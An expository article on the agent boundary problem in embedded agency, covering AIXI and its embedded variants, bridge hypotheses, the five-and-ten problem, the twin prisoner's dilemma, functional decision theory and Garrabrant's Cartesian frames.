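# Where an agent ends: the agent boundary problem in embedded agency

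## What the agent boundary problem is

In the theory of rational agency, the agent boundary problem is how to tell, from a full description of a world, which part of that world is an agent and which events are the agent's actions. The problem doesn't arise in standard theories of rational choice, because they assume an agent that is already separate from its environment and connected to it by two fixed channels, an input for observations and an output for actions. But a person, an animal or a robot is made of the same matter as its surroundings, and a particle-by-particle description of the world would not mark where the agent stops.

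*Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) is the best-known statement of the problem. Demski and Garrabrant call an agent embedded if it is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. A dualistic, or Cartesian, agent stands outside its environment and only exchanges observations and actions with it.

### Alexei, Emmy and AIXI

Two characters, Alexei and Emmy, illustrate the contrast. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on a screen and affects it only through a controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can search for the presses that score best without ever thinking about himself, because he is not part of the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to improve, with no screen or controller between her and it, and her choice is itself part of that world. Since she will take exactly one action,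 it is unclear what it means for her to compare it with the actions she won't take.

The clearest formal model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the definition into one line:

aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

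The line is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that represents one hypothesis about the environment. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. It runs q on the agent's actions a₁…aₘ and outputs a string of percepts, each made up of an observation o and a reward r. AIXI keeps only the programs whose output matches its percepts so far. It gives each one the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a program that is one bit shorter gets twice the weight.

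The rest of the line describes planning. AIXI adds up the rewards from the current cycle k to the last cycle m, averages the total over the percepts that the surviving programs predict, and picks the action with the highest average. Maximizing and averaging alternate because a later action can depend on percepts that arrive before it. No computer could compute this exactly. The choices are only limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody watching it could be sure when they had settled.

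The boundary is in the expression U(q, a₁…aₘ), where every program q takes actions as input and outputs percepts. A program q may describe a world as complicated as ours, with robots and computers in it, but no q generates the agent's actions, which come from the arg max outside every q. AIXI also could not be one of its own hypotheses, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", an agent whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite, and they too compare it to a person playing a video game. The usual example of what such an agent cannot represent is dropping an anvil on its own head. According to Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, nothing that happens in a Cartesian universe can kill the agent or change how it thinks.

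Demski and Garrabrant list four properties that set embedded agents apart from AIXI:

- they have no well-defined input/output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of parts similar to those of the environment.

The boundary problem is the lack of well-defined input and output channels between an agent and its environment. Looking more closely at the world will not solve it, because the agent is made of the same material as everything else. Self-reasoning adds a further difficulty, because an agent that can predict its own action has trouble treating that action as open. Self-improvement mostly raises other questions, about whether an agent can trust its successors. Size bears on the boundary less directly, since it mainly prevents the agent from holding a complete model of the world, which is a separate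 problem. But a large world can also contain copies of the agent. If it does, the agent's choices show up in more than one place, and no single channel carries them. Demski and Garrabrant make this last connection themselves, to warn against treating the four properties as separate.

### Three questions

The boundary problem splits into three questions:

1. Which part of the world is the agent?
2. Which events are its outputs?
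3. What would follow if those outputs were different?

AIXI's definition settles all of these questions before the agent does anything. The agent is whatever computes the arg max, its outputs are the symbols a₁ to aₘ, and the result of a different output is whatever q prints when U runs it on a different string. For Emmy, all of these questions are open. If she keeps half her memories in a notebook, the notebook may count as part of her. Her output might be the current in a motor wire, the movement of her arm or the sentence she writes. Her body also heats the room, but few people would call that a choice.

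Researchers have approached the agent boundary problem from different starting points. Those who study naturalized induction, the problem of learning world models that contain the learner as a physical part, begin by locating the agent. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames formalism treats the division between agent and environment as a choice of description. Researchers who study Markov blankets look for the division in patterns of statistical independence.

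### The five-and-ten problem

Asking what would follow from a different output is hard even when the answer is obvious. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It reasons about itself as one more part of the world, and it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $5. The common way to value an action is to condition on it, which means working out the expected payoff given that the agent takes it. Conditional probability is a ratio:

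P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(takes $10 and gets $10) / P(takes $10)

The agent's certainty makes both the numerator and the denominator 0, so the expected value of taking the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

The conditioning rule in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) avoids this error by having the agent skip any action with probability 0, but the problem remains. An agent certain that it will take the $5 has only that action left to consider, so it takes the $5 and its belief proves accurate. An ideal Bayesian agent could plausibly be this certain. Probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so such an agent should already know what it will do if it knows its own source code.

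An agent that relies on proofs fails more strangely. It takes the $5 if it can prove a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", with x greater than y. Otherwise it takes the $10. A proof that taking the $5 gets it $5 and taking the $10 gets it nothing would make it take the $5. The sentence would then be true, because an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. So the agent, given enough time, finds this spurious proof and takes the $5.

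Demski and Garrabrant concede that the example depends on a lopsided design, in which the $10 is the default and only the $5 needs a proof. An agent that searched short proofs first and acted on whatever it found would take the $10 here. But as the universe gets harder to predict, honest proofs get longer while spurious ones hardly do, so in a complicated enough world the agent finds the spurious proof first.

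A little uncertainty about the action makes the ratio defined, but not necessarily sensible. For example, an agent that always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits will judge going right by what happens to damaged agents. Another repair is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random. Garrabrant (2017) explains in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* why some data of this kind seem necessary. An agent never observes the result of an action it does not take, so a false belief about that result goes uncorrected. Garrabrant also describes a case where the random trials mislead the agent. The agent earns a modest reward for taking the 10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor cannot foresee the random trials, so its prediction does not change with them, and in the trials the 10 always looks better. The agent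 therefore settles on the 10 and misses the larger reward.

People see at once that the agent should take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because people look at the problem from outside. Whoever states the problem describes a universe that pays out whatever the agent picks, then supplies an agent, and can replace that agent if it does badly. This requires a universe with an agent-shaped hole already cut in it, and Demski and Garrabrant remark that cutting the hole "is most of the work". An agent given the hole ready-made could treat its payoff as a function of its action, as Alexei does, and would easily take the $10. Emmy cannot treat her payoff this way because she does not observe her functional relationship to the world.

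There may be no correct way to divide an agent from its environment, and agents may simply invent their counterfactuals. Demski and Garrabrant take that possibility seriously but do not think it removes the problem. When people choose the $10, they evidently do something that formal reasoners keep failing to do.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Sometimes several pieces of the world fit the hole equally well. In the twin prisoner's dilemma an agent plays against a psychological duplicate. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in exactly the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs, with the agent's own listed first:

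| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 / $1,000,000 | $0 / $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 / $0 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

If "I" refers only to the copy in this room, the twin's move is part of the environment, and the agent compares its own payoffs with the twin's move held fixed. Defecting pays $1,000 more whichever move the twin makes, so the agent defects. The twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. If "I" refers to both copies, they can only make the same move, so the agent cooperates, because each copy then gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The payoffs and physical facts are the same on both readings, which differ only in where they draw the agent's boundary.

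An agent that follows causal decision theory values an act by what it causes, so it draws its boundary around one body and defects. An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news. It cooperates, because its own cooperation is strong evidence that its twin cooperates too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of learning agents on this kind of reasoning. These agents predict their own actions along with their percepts, so they treat what they do as information about similar agents.

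The evidential approach has the advantage of never having to decide whether the twin is part of "I", but it has two drawbacks. The agent must stay unsure of its own action, or the 0/0 problem returns. It also responds to correlations it should ignore. In a standard example, a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading of the theory, an evidential agent gives up smoking even though this doesn't improve its health.

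Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory to respond to the twin and ignore the lesion. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Two working calculators both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's answer, and the twins' decisions match for the same reason. When the agent imagines its function returning "defect", it has to imagine that result in both rooms, so it cooperates. The lesion does not compute the agent's function, so it stays the same when the agent imagines choosing otherwise, and the agent smokes. Levinstein and Soares (2020) write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the agent controls its twin's algorithm because the two algorithms are the same. In effect, everything that runs the function counts as the agent.

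To use this answer, a functional theorist needs a graph of everything that would change if the function returned a different value, whereas a causal theorist needs a graph of what causes what. Since a function returns its value by logical necessity, the functional theorist's graph has to cover logically impossible cases. Yudkowsky and Soares supply the graph by hand in their examples, and they call deducing it from observation "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory.

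The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects that the theory also fails to say where the boundary lies. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch (2022) asks how two nearly identical algorithms recognize, or decide, that they implement the same function. Critch's short answer is that they still have to draw lines in the space of possible algorithms to settle what counts as an algorithm's inputs, outputs and internals, and what lies outside it. The theory moves the boundary question from physical space into the space of algorithms without answering it. Critch's own proposal defines a boundary by an approximate causal separation of inside from outside.

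In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) similarly argues that no fact settles which algorithm a physical process runs until someone has interpreted its inputs and outputs. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two run different algorithms if the sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same algorithm in different notation if the foreign country uses it to mark positive numbers. On this view, an agent has to know which events are outputs before it can use functional decision theory to locate its copies.

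The objection is weakest for exact duplicates, because any interpretation applied in the same way to both will find the same function in each. It matters more for predictors and near-copies, whose physical workings differ from the agent's. MacAskill grants that a good theory of physical computation could answer the objection, but most existing theories allow one process to run very many algorithms at once. An agent that relied on one of these theories might have to count part of the US economy as itself, because that part's workings happened to match the agent's function.

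## AIXI and bridge hypotheses: learning which part of the world is you

Naturalized induction requires the agent to learn its own place in the world. Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* (2020) adds that the agent must treat its data and hypotheses as physical. AIXI does not meet this requirement, as the anvil example shows.

### The anvil problem

Suppose a robot runs a close approximation of AIXI and considers dropping an anvil on its head. The anvil would crush the computer that picks the robot's actions, but none of AIXI's hypotheses can include this event, because they all take its actions as given. The closest hypothesis is a program that stops outputting percepts, which AIXI counts as zero reward from then on.

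Bensinger (2014) says in *Bridge Collapse* that a physical reasoner may need to assign a probability to an anvil destroying it. One commenter replied that an ordinary agent can do this indirectly, by treating "destroys me" as "puts the world in a state where I can never earn reward again." Bensinger accepted the point but thought it too narrow, because an agent needs to know all the physical conditions that its computations depend on, and death is only one of them.

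Hutter has maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil. He argues that people believed in immaterial souls for centuries and mostly got along fine. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist who works with Hutter, disagreed for some time. They eventually found that they were assuming different rules for what AIXI does after an action it did not choose. AIXI's definition covers only the histories that its own choices can produce, so it has to be extended to cover what AIXI does after engineers force a different action with an electrode in its "brain".

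The simplest extension has AIXI accept the recorded history and act as well as it can from there. AIXI then treats the forced action as if someone else had briefly taken control, so it learns nothing from that action about how its environment works. It would therefore never learn from brain surgery, however often repeated, that its choices depend on its brain.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the name "hardened AIXI" to a second version, which he and Hutter devised. At every step it recalculates the actions it would have chosen, given its percepts, and uses those in place of the recorded ones. If it can see its own movements, it can compare what it chose with what its body did and put any mismatch down to the environment. Wyeth proved an exact form of this claim. Let μ be the environment, f a rule that corrupts actions on their way out, and μ_f an environment with the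 same corruption built in. Then

V(hardened AIXI corrupted by f, in μ) = V(AIXI, in μ_f)

where V is the expected reward. If f is computable, μ_f is an ordinary environment that AIXI can learn about like any other.

This may be enough to save the robot. Engineers would first tamper with its hardware in small, harmless ways, and it would learn that the tampering follows physical laws. It could then infer that an anvil would permanently corrupt its actions. The repair is only practical, because hardened AIXI still cannot represent its choices as products of its brain. The repair also depends on the engineers' guidance and on a very good approximation of AIXI. Hutter's comparison with people has a weakness too, since people feel pain, and those who can't feel it injure themselves, sometimes fatally. Wyeth agrees that a reward signal resembling pain would be sensible to add.

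### Cai and the colored tiles

A more direct approach is to give the agent hypotheses about where it is. Bensinger's example is an imaginary agent called Cai, which experiences a sequence of colors, cyan (C), yellow (Y) and magenta (M), and has to predict what comes next:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY ????

Cai supposes that it lives in a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that change according to fixed local rules. The grid is three by three, each tile is white, black or gray, and Cai is the black tile in the center. Tiles affect only the neighbors they share an edge with, so Cai can sense only four tiles. It guesses that each group of four colors shows the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

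To test any theory of the tiles, Cai needs a rule that connects tiles with colors. Bensinger calls such a rule a bridge hypothesis when the agent holds it as an uncertain belief that evidence can change. Here are two complete hypotheses that fit all sixteen colors:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and gray looks magenta. | The same, except that a gray tile to the north looks cyan. |
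| Physics | Neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white and a gray one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile. | Neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades. |
| Next four colors | CYCM | CMCM |

The two hypotheses explain the cyan in the third position of the third group differently. On Hypothesis A, the northern tile really had turned black, and the physics needs extra rules to explain why. On Hypothesis B, the tile was gray and only looked black, so the physics stays simple and the extra rule goes into the bridge hypothesis. The choice also affects what Cai believes about tiles it can't see. Hypothesis B puts a gray tile in the upper-left corner, where Hypothesis A puts a white one, so their next predictions differ.

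A simplicity prior that scored only the physics would favor B, and one that scored only the bridge would favor A. Either policy goes wrong if Cai applies it consistently. With free bridges, the universe could be a single apricot, with a separate and elaborate rule connecting each of its atoms to some experience. With free physics, the world could consist of objects shaped exactly like Cai's sensations, because that makes the bridge trivial. The prior therefore has to charge for both parts together. In the style of AIXI's weights, this would be

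weight = 2^(−[ℓ(physics) + ℓ(bridge)])

where ℓ is again a length in bits. The rule does not guarantee a winner. A and B may come out close enough that only more colors can decide between them.

If designers built in one fixed bridge to avoid the issue, the agent would be more confident in it than is justified, because the designers are not certain how the agent's perceptions arise from physics, and its hardware may change. Bridges can also link a decision the agent experiences to the movement that follows, so an agent could in principle use them to learn which physical events are its outputs. They can also link experience to hardware. For example, an AI that examined its own transistors under a microscope would still need to work out whether a positive voltage corresponds to a 1 or a 0 in its introspection.

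In both of its hypotheses, Cai is a single black tile, which is far too simple to carry out Cai's reasoning. Either the reasoning happens outside the grid, as it would for a Cartesian agent, or the world is much more complicated than Cai thinks.

Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a model of the world plus a bridge is the right structure for an embedded agent's beliefs. One reason for doubt is that the bridge, which locates the agent in physics, starts from a boundary around the agent's data. Before Cai can ask which tiles cause its experiences, something must already have separated those experiences from everything else in the world.

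Kosoy and Appel (2021) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that bridges also favor the observer's point of view. Suppose a towel thrown over an AI's camera turns every pixel black. "All pixels are black" is a very short description of the AI's percepts, so a hypothesis on which the laws of physics change when this happens is only slightly longer than one on which they stay the same, and the AI has to take it seriously. In physical terms, the event is a complicated arrangement of cloth and glass, and no physicist would expect the laws of nature to depend on it.

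### Finding oneself by source code

Kosoy and Appel's alternative describes the world from no particular point of view and has the agent search for itself there. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. The bridge transform uses this belief to determine which programs the universe runs. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains the idea with an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent knows its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. It supposes first that this program returns "lift the left hand" when given an input that includes seeing a red room, and then that it returns "lift the right hand". If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe is running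 the program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts a red room.

The test only works if both outputs are still open. Nobody can compare a world where 2 + 2 is 4 with one where it is 5, so the universe always counts as running 2 + 2. If the agent uses a single probability distribution, nearly every program counts as running in this way. Kosoy and Appel therefore use sets of distributions, which can leave a program's output without a definite probability, and the agent judges each policy by the worst case in the set. But a finer description of physics might always reveal more programs, so the agent can never be sure that a program is not running. If it wanted a program not to run, the worst case would be that it runs anyway. Its preferences must therefore obey a "monotonicity principle", under which running more programs is never worse. The destruction of the universe is then always the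 worst outcome, although people can easily imagine worse. Kosoy regards this as the strongest objection to the theory, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) proposes new definitions that remove the requirement. The agent in the original theory still begins with its source code and with fixed sets of possible actions and observations.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Another line of research keeps AIXI's machinery but has the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyze one such agent, joint AIXI. It applies the universal distribution, a mixture of hypotheses that favors simple ones, to the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, where each a is an action and each e is a percept. To plan, it uses the probability of the next percept given the history so far and the action it is considering. Its own actions also count as evidence, because each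 one shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave it a higher probability.

Joint AIXI, like AIXI, is too complex to be one of its own hypotheses. The usual proofs that a Bayesian learner learns to predict well therefore don't apply, because they require the truth to be among the learner's hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter instead study the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

They test the predictor on about the simplest environment there is. The agent outputs a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns the same digit as a reward:

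P(eₜ | history, aₜ) = 1 if eₜ = aₜ, and 0 otherwise

The pattern is simple, yet for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on it. The probability it assigns to the correct next digit keeps falling short of 1, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of rewards, given the actions, shrinks to 0. AIXI's own predictor can't fail this way. The copying program is one of its hypotheses and is never wrong, so the probability of the whole run stays above a fixed positive number. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis that describes the copying perfectly can lose weight because it predicts the actions badly.

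Normalizing the universal distribution removes this particular failure. The distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs never produce another symbol. Normalization divides each probability by their total, so that they add up to exactly 1. The predictor then eventually learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that this result does not extend to stochastic environments, but the question is open.

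Wyeth and Hutter's failure result is also limited. It shows that joint AIXI's predictor can fail under hostile conditions, but not that the agent itself behaves badly in any reasonable environment. The action sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles remove the mismatch between the agent and its hypotheses. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. A program can query it, for example, to learn whether another program outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold. Adding an ordinary oracle to the agent would not remove the mismatch, because it would give the agent abilities that its hypotheses lack.

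A program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite, which seems to create a paradox. The oracle avoids this because it can answer at random when the probability of outputting 1 is exactly at the threshold. The program then outputs 1 with exactly that probability, so no answer is false.

Using a reflective oracle, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built a version of AIXI that is no more complex than the environments it considers. An environment that contains the agent can therefore be one of the agent's hypotheses, and the usual convergence proofs apply again. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable. However, there are many reflective oracles and no obvious reason to prefer one over another. The agent still has unlimited computing power, which no real embedded agent has.

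Wyeth combines the oracle with joint prediction in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. It chooses only its current action and predicts the later ones:

aₜ := arg max(a) E[discounted future reward | history, a]

AIXI's formula has a maximum at every future step because AIXI assumes that it will choose well each time. The formula here has a single maximum, and the expectation E is taken over the agent's later actions as well as its percepts.

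Wyeth illustrates the benefit of this with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. The radiation in some rooms is strong enough to flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly. A self-predicting robot can learn that it misbehaves in radioactive rooms and count this against going in.

The same humility can hold an agent back. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent that swims very well wants to reach a neighboring island. It isn't sure whether it would swim or let itself sink once in the water, so it may never jump in and never find out that it would have swum. An agent that trusted its own plans would jump, but it would also walk back into the radioactive room. Wyeth suspects that some such tradeoff is unavoidable.

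The two repairs also locate the agent's output at different points. Suppose faulty wiring always swaps two actions. Hardened AIXI counts its internal choice as the output, so it can learn to choose the "wrong" action to get the right result. Self-reflective AIXI counts the action that comes out of the wiring as the output, so it selects the action it wants carried out, and the wiring carries out the other one. Wyeth finds this acceptable because a decision theory is supposed to recommend actions to an agent that controls them.

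Wyeth makes a similar point about a puzzle by Nate Soares, in which a box destroys its prizes if it detects too much heat from an agent's computing. Soares argued that AIXI could not understand the danger because it doesn't know that it runs on hardware. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controlled its own computations would learn what heats it up. Whether it does control them depends on where one draws the boundary around AIXI.

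Self-reflective AIXI also avoids the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem, because it gives every finite history a nonzero probability. Wyeth leaves open what happens when learning pushes the probability of an action very close to zero.

One of his observations suggests that a boundary in the agent's prior may matter less than it seems. An earlier design, Self-AIXI, keeps separate beliefs about its own policy and the environment, whereas self-reflective AIXI has one joint belief about both. With a reflective oracle, the probabilities that the two designs assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor. An agent can learn whether it is embedded or effectively separate from either starting point.

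### Many agents and labeled histories

Meulemans and colleagues extend self-prediction to worlds with several learning agents. Each agent's hypotheses are "universes", which generate its actions and percepts together. A simplicity prior favors universes in which other agents resemble this one, because two agents that run similar code take fewer bits to describe than two unrelated ones. This gives the agent a reason to treat its own actions as evidence about the others. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to let such agents predict one another consistently. They also construct an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor, a universal predictor whose hypotheses can include programs that use the predictor itself.

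When one of these agents has to act, though, the division between agent and environment returns. A universe produces actions and percepts alike, so it does not directly give the agent a function to maximize. Meulemans and colleagues first extract one, by keeping the universe's predictions of percepts and replacing its predictions of actions with a policy π that the agent can vary:

P(history) = π(a₁) · ρ(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ρ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

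Here ρ is the agent's mixture of universes. The extraction is easy because the history alternates between actions and percepts, and the agent knows which is which. Joint AIXI and self-reflective AIXI also rely on knowing this. They can learn what tends to produce the symbols in the action positions, including that radiation sometimes does, but they don't have to discover that those positions hold their actions. Emmy has no such record, so before she could use any of these methods, someone would have to decide which physical events go in the action positions.

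Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012, with a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

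## Cartesian frames: the boundary as a choice of description

Joint AIXI and its relatives need a history in which the actions are already labeled, but the theory of Cartesian frames does not. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant treats the division between agent and environment as something the describer imposes on the world, and derives versions of inputs and outputs from that division.

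### Options, environments and worlds

Let W be a set of possible worlds. Each world can be a complete history of the universe or something much coarser, such as a note of the weather and who carried an umbrella. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple

C = (A, E, ·), with · : A × E → W

A is the set of options open to the agent, E is the set of ways the environment could be, and a · e is the world that results from option a in environment e. A finite frame is a matrix, with a row for each option, a column for each environment and a world in each cell. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) call it a generalized decision matrix in *Cartesian Frames*. Its entries are usually worlds instead of payoffs, because the theory concerns what an agent could do and leaves aside what it should do.

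The definition doesn't mention inputs, outputs or time. An option can be a single action or a policy for a whole lifetime. Four further definitions recover something like inputs and outputs from the matrix. Let S be a set of worlds, such as all the worlds in which woolly mammoths exist.

- The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S.
- It can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S.
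- It can control S if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It can observe S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option a that gives the same world as a₀ whenever a's result is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever it isn't.

Controllable sets replace outputs, and observable sets replace inputs. An agent observes whether it is raining if, for any two things it can do, it can do one in the rain and the other in the sun. This definition does not involve sense organs. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who summarized the theory in the Alignment Newsletter, notes that it is strict, since an agent that lacks even one such conditional policy does not observe whether it is raining.

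### The umbrella example

In a 2020 talk, also called *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant worked through a small example. An agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and the weather is either rain or sun. The four worlds are ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (no umbrella, rain) and ns (no umbrella, sun).

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

The agent can ensure {ur, us}, the set of worlds where it has an umbrella, by taking the top row. It can prevent the same set by taking the bottom row, so it controls whether it has an umbrella. It can also ensure any larger set that contains a whole row, such as {ur, us, nr}, but it can't prevent those. It controls only {ur, us} and {nr, ns}. It does not observe the rain, because that would require the row "ur, ns", which isn't in the matrix. It observes only the empty set and W, and only trivially,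 because no world is in the empty set and every world is in W.

Now let the agent see the weather before it decides. This adds two conditional policies:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us |

The rows now cover every combination of a choice in the rain with a choice in the sun. For any two rows, some row matches the first in the rain and the second in the sun, so the agent observes {ur, nr}, the worlds where it rains, and {us, ns}, the worlds where it doesn't. It also controls two more sets, {ur, ns} and {nr, us}, because it can choose to carry its umbrella only in the rain or only in the sun.

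Finally, suppose a meteor might hit the Earth before the agent is born. This adds a third column, in which every entry is m. Every set the agent can ensure now contains m, and every set it can prevent excludes m. No set does both, so the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure {ur, us, m}, which means having an umbrella unless the meteor strikes. The agent also counts as observing the meteor, although it never exists in the world where the meteor strikes. All its options lead to the same result there, so it trivially satisfies any conditional policy.

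In Garrabrant's theory, an agent's outputs are its controllable sets. Garrabrant considers using ensurable sets instead, so that an agent whose existence is uncertain would still have outputs, but adds an operation called "assume" that deletes columns. If we assume that no meteor strikes, the agent regains everything it controlled before.

### No set is both controllable and observable

The agent that sees the weather controls its umbrella and observes the rain, but no set of possible worlds is both controllable and observable for it. The same is true in every frame where E is nonempty.

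Suppose an agent could both control and observe S. Because it controls S, it has an option a₀ whose row is entirely inside S and an option a₁ whose row is entirely outside. Because it observes S, it also has an option a that copies a₁ when the result is in S and copies a₀ when it isn't. For any environment e, if a · e is in S, then it equals a₁ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, then it equals a₀ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictions, so no such S exists.

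Option a would have to do the opposite of whatever it does, like the program that queries an oracle about its own output. The same reasoning, applied to one column at a time, shows that every column lies either entirely inside an observable set or entirely outside it. So the environment alone determines whether an observable fact holds. But not every fact that the environment alone determines is observable. In the two-row umbrella matrix, the environment determines the weather, but the agent cannot respond to it.

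A bystander with one option observes everything, while an agent that picks the world outright, in a frame with a single column, observes only the trivial sets. Garrabrant explains these strange-sounding results by saying that "observe" here means having something to condition a choice on. An agent that can make a fact true or false cannot also treat that fact as given.

The theorem also suggests that the facts an agent observes come earlier in time than the facts it controls. Shah illustrates this with a game of chess between Alice and Bob. In a frame that covers all of Alice's moves, she does not observe Bob's first move, because her own first move can't depend on it. An operation called externalizing transfers her first move to the environment. In the resulting frame, which covers the rest of her decisions, she does observe Bob's first move. As the game continues, the agent's boundary shifts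 each time Alice plays, and she controls less and observes more.

### The mouth or the words

Garrabrant gives the example of a speaker who, like Emmy, has more than one candidate for an output, in this case the movement of the mouth or the words. In a Cartesian frame, both are controllable, meaning that the speaker can make them true or false, and nobody has to decide which is the real output.

This makes the exact position of the boundary less important, but the result depends on which environments the frame includes. If E contains an environment in which the speaker has lost her voice, she may still control her mouth, but she no longer controls whether the words come out. The meteor has a larger effect of the same kind, because adding that single column removes everything the agent controlled. Which events count as the agent's outputs therefore depends partly on which environments are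 possible, and those are given as part of the frame.

### Teams and players

In this theory, different parts of the world can be treated as the agent, because one set of worlds admits many frames. Shah's example is a sports team. If the team is the agent, the environment is the field and the opposing side. If one player is the agent, the environment also includes the player's teammates.

Suppose Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the only two possible worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed". Treated as one agent, they have two options and an environment with only one state, so they control whether the button gets pressed. In Alice's own frame, Bob is part of the environment. She can ensure that the button gets pressed but can't prevent it, because Bob might press it, so she controls nothing. If the description of each world also included who pressed the button, she would control whether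 she pressed it. An agent's powers therefore depend on how detailed the worlds are as well as on where the boundary is drawn.

Garrabrant compares frames by means of morphisms. A morphism from (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F

The function g translates one agent's options into the other's, and h translates environments in the opposite direction. If a morphism exists, the agent with options B is at least as strong as the agent with options A. There is a morphism from Alice's frame to the team's, in which h translates the team's environment into "Bob does nothing". There is none in the other direction, because the team can guarantee that the button stays unpressed and Alice can't.

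Each of the two readings of the twin prisoner's dilemma can be written exactly as a Cartesian frame. If "I" refers to one body, the matrix has two rows and two columns. If "I" refers to both copies, the matrix has two rows and one column, which leaves out the worlds where the twins act differently. The formalism has no rule for choosing between the two readings.

### Dividing objects and factoring states

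In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), Garrabrant distinguishes two ways to separate an agent from its environment. Suppose the world is a set R of basic objects, such as atoms, each of which can be in several states. The obvious method is to sort the objects into those inside the agent and those outside it:

R = R(inside) ⊔ R(outside)

The symbol ⊔ means that the two groups don't overlap. The alternative is to work with the state space Ω, the set of all ways to assign a state to every object, and to factor it:

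Ω = A × E

Each state of the world is then a pair, made up of a state of the agent and a state of the environment.

Every way of sorting the objects produces a factorization, but some factorizations don't come from sorting objects. In the umbrella example, sorting would put the umbrella inside the agent and the weather outside. The four worlds also factor into the weather and whether the umbrella matches it. These two facts together determine the world, but the second is a relation between the umbrella and the weather, not a property of either one. Garrabrant points out that an agent's basic choice could just as well be whether to match the weather. Always carrying the umbrella would then be the policy that depends on the weather, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either description.

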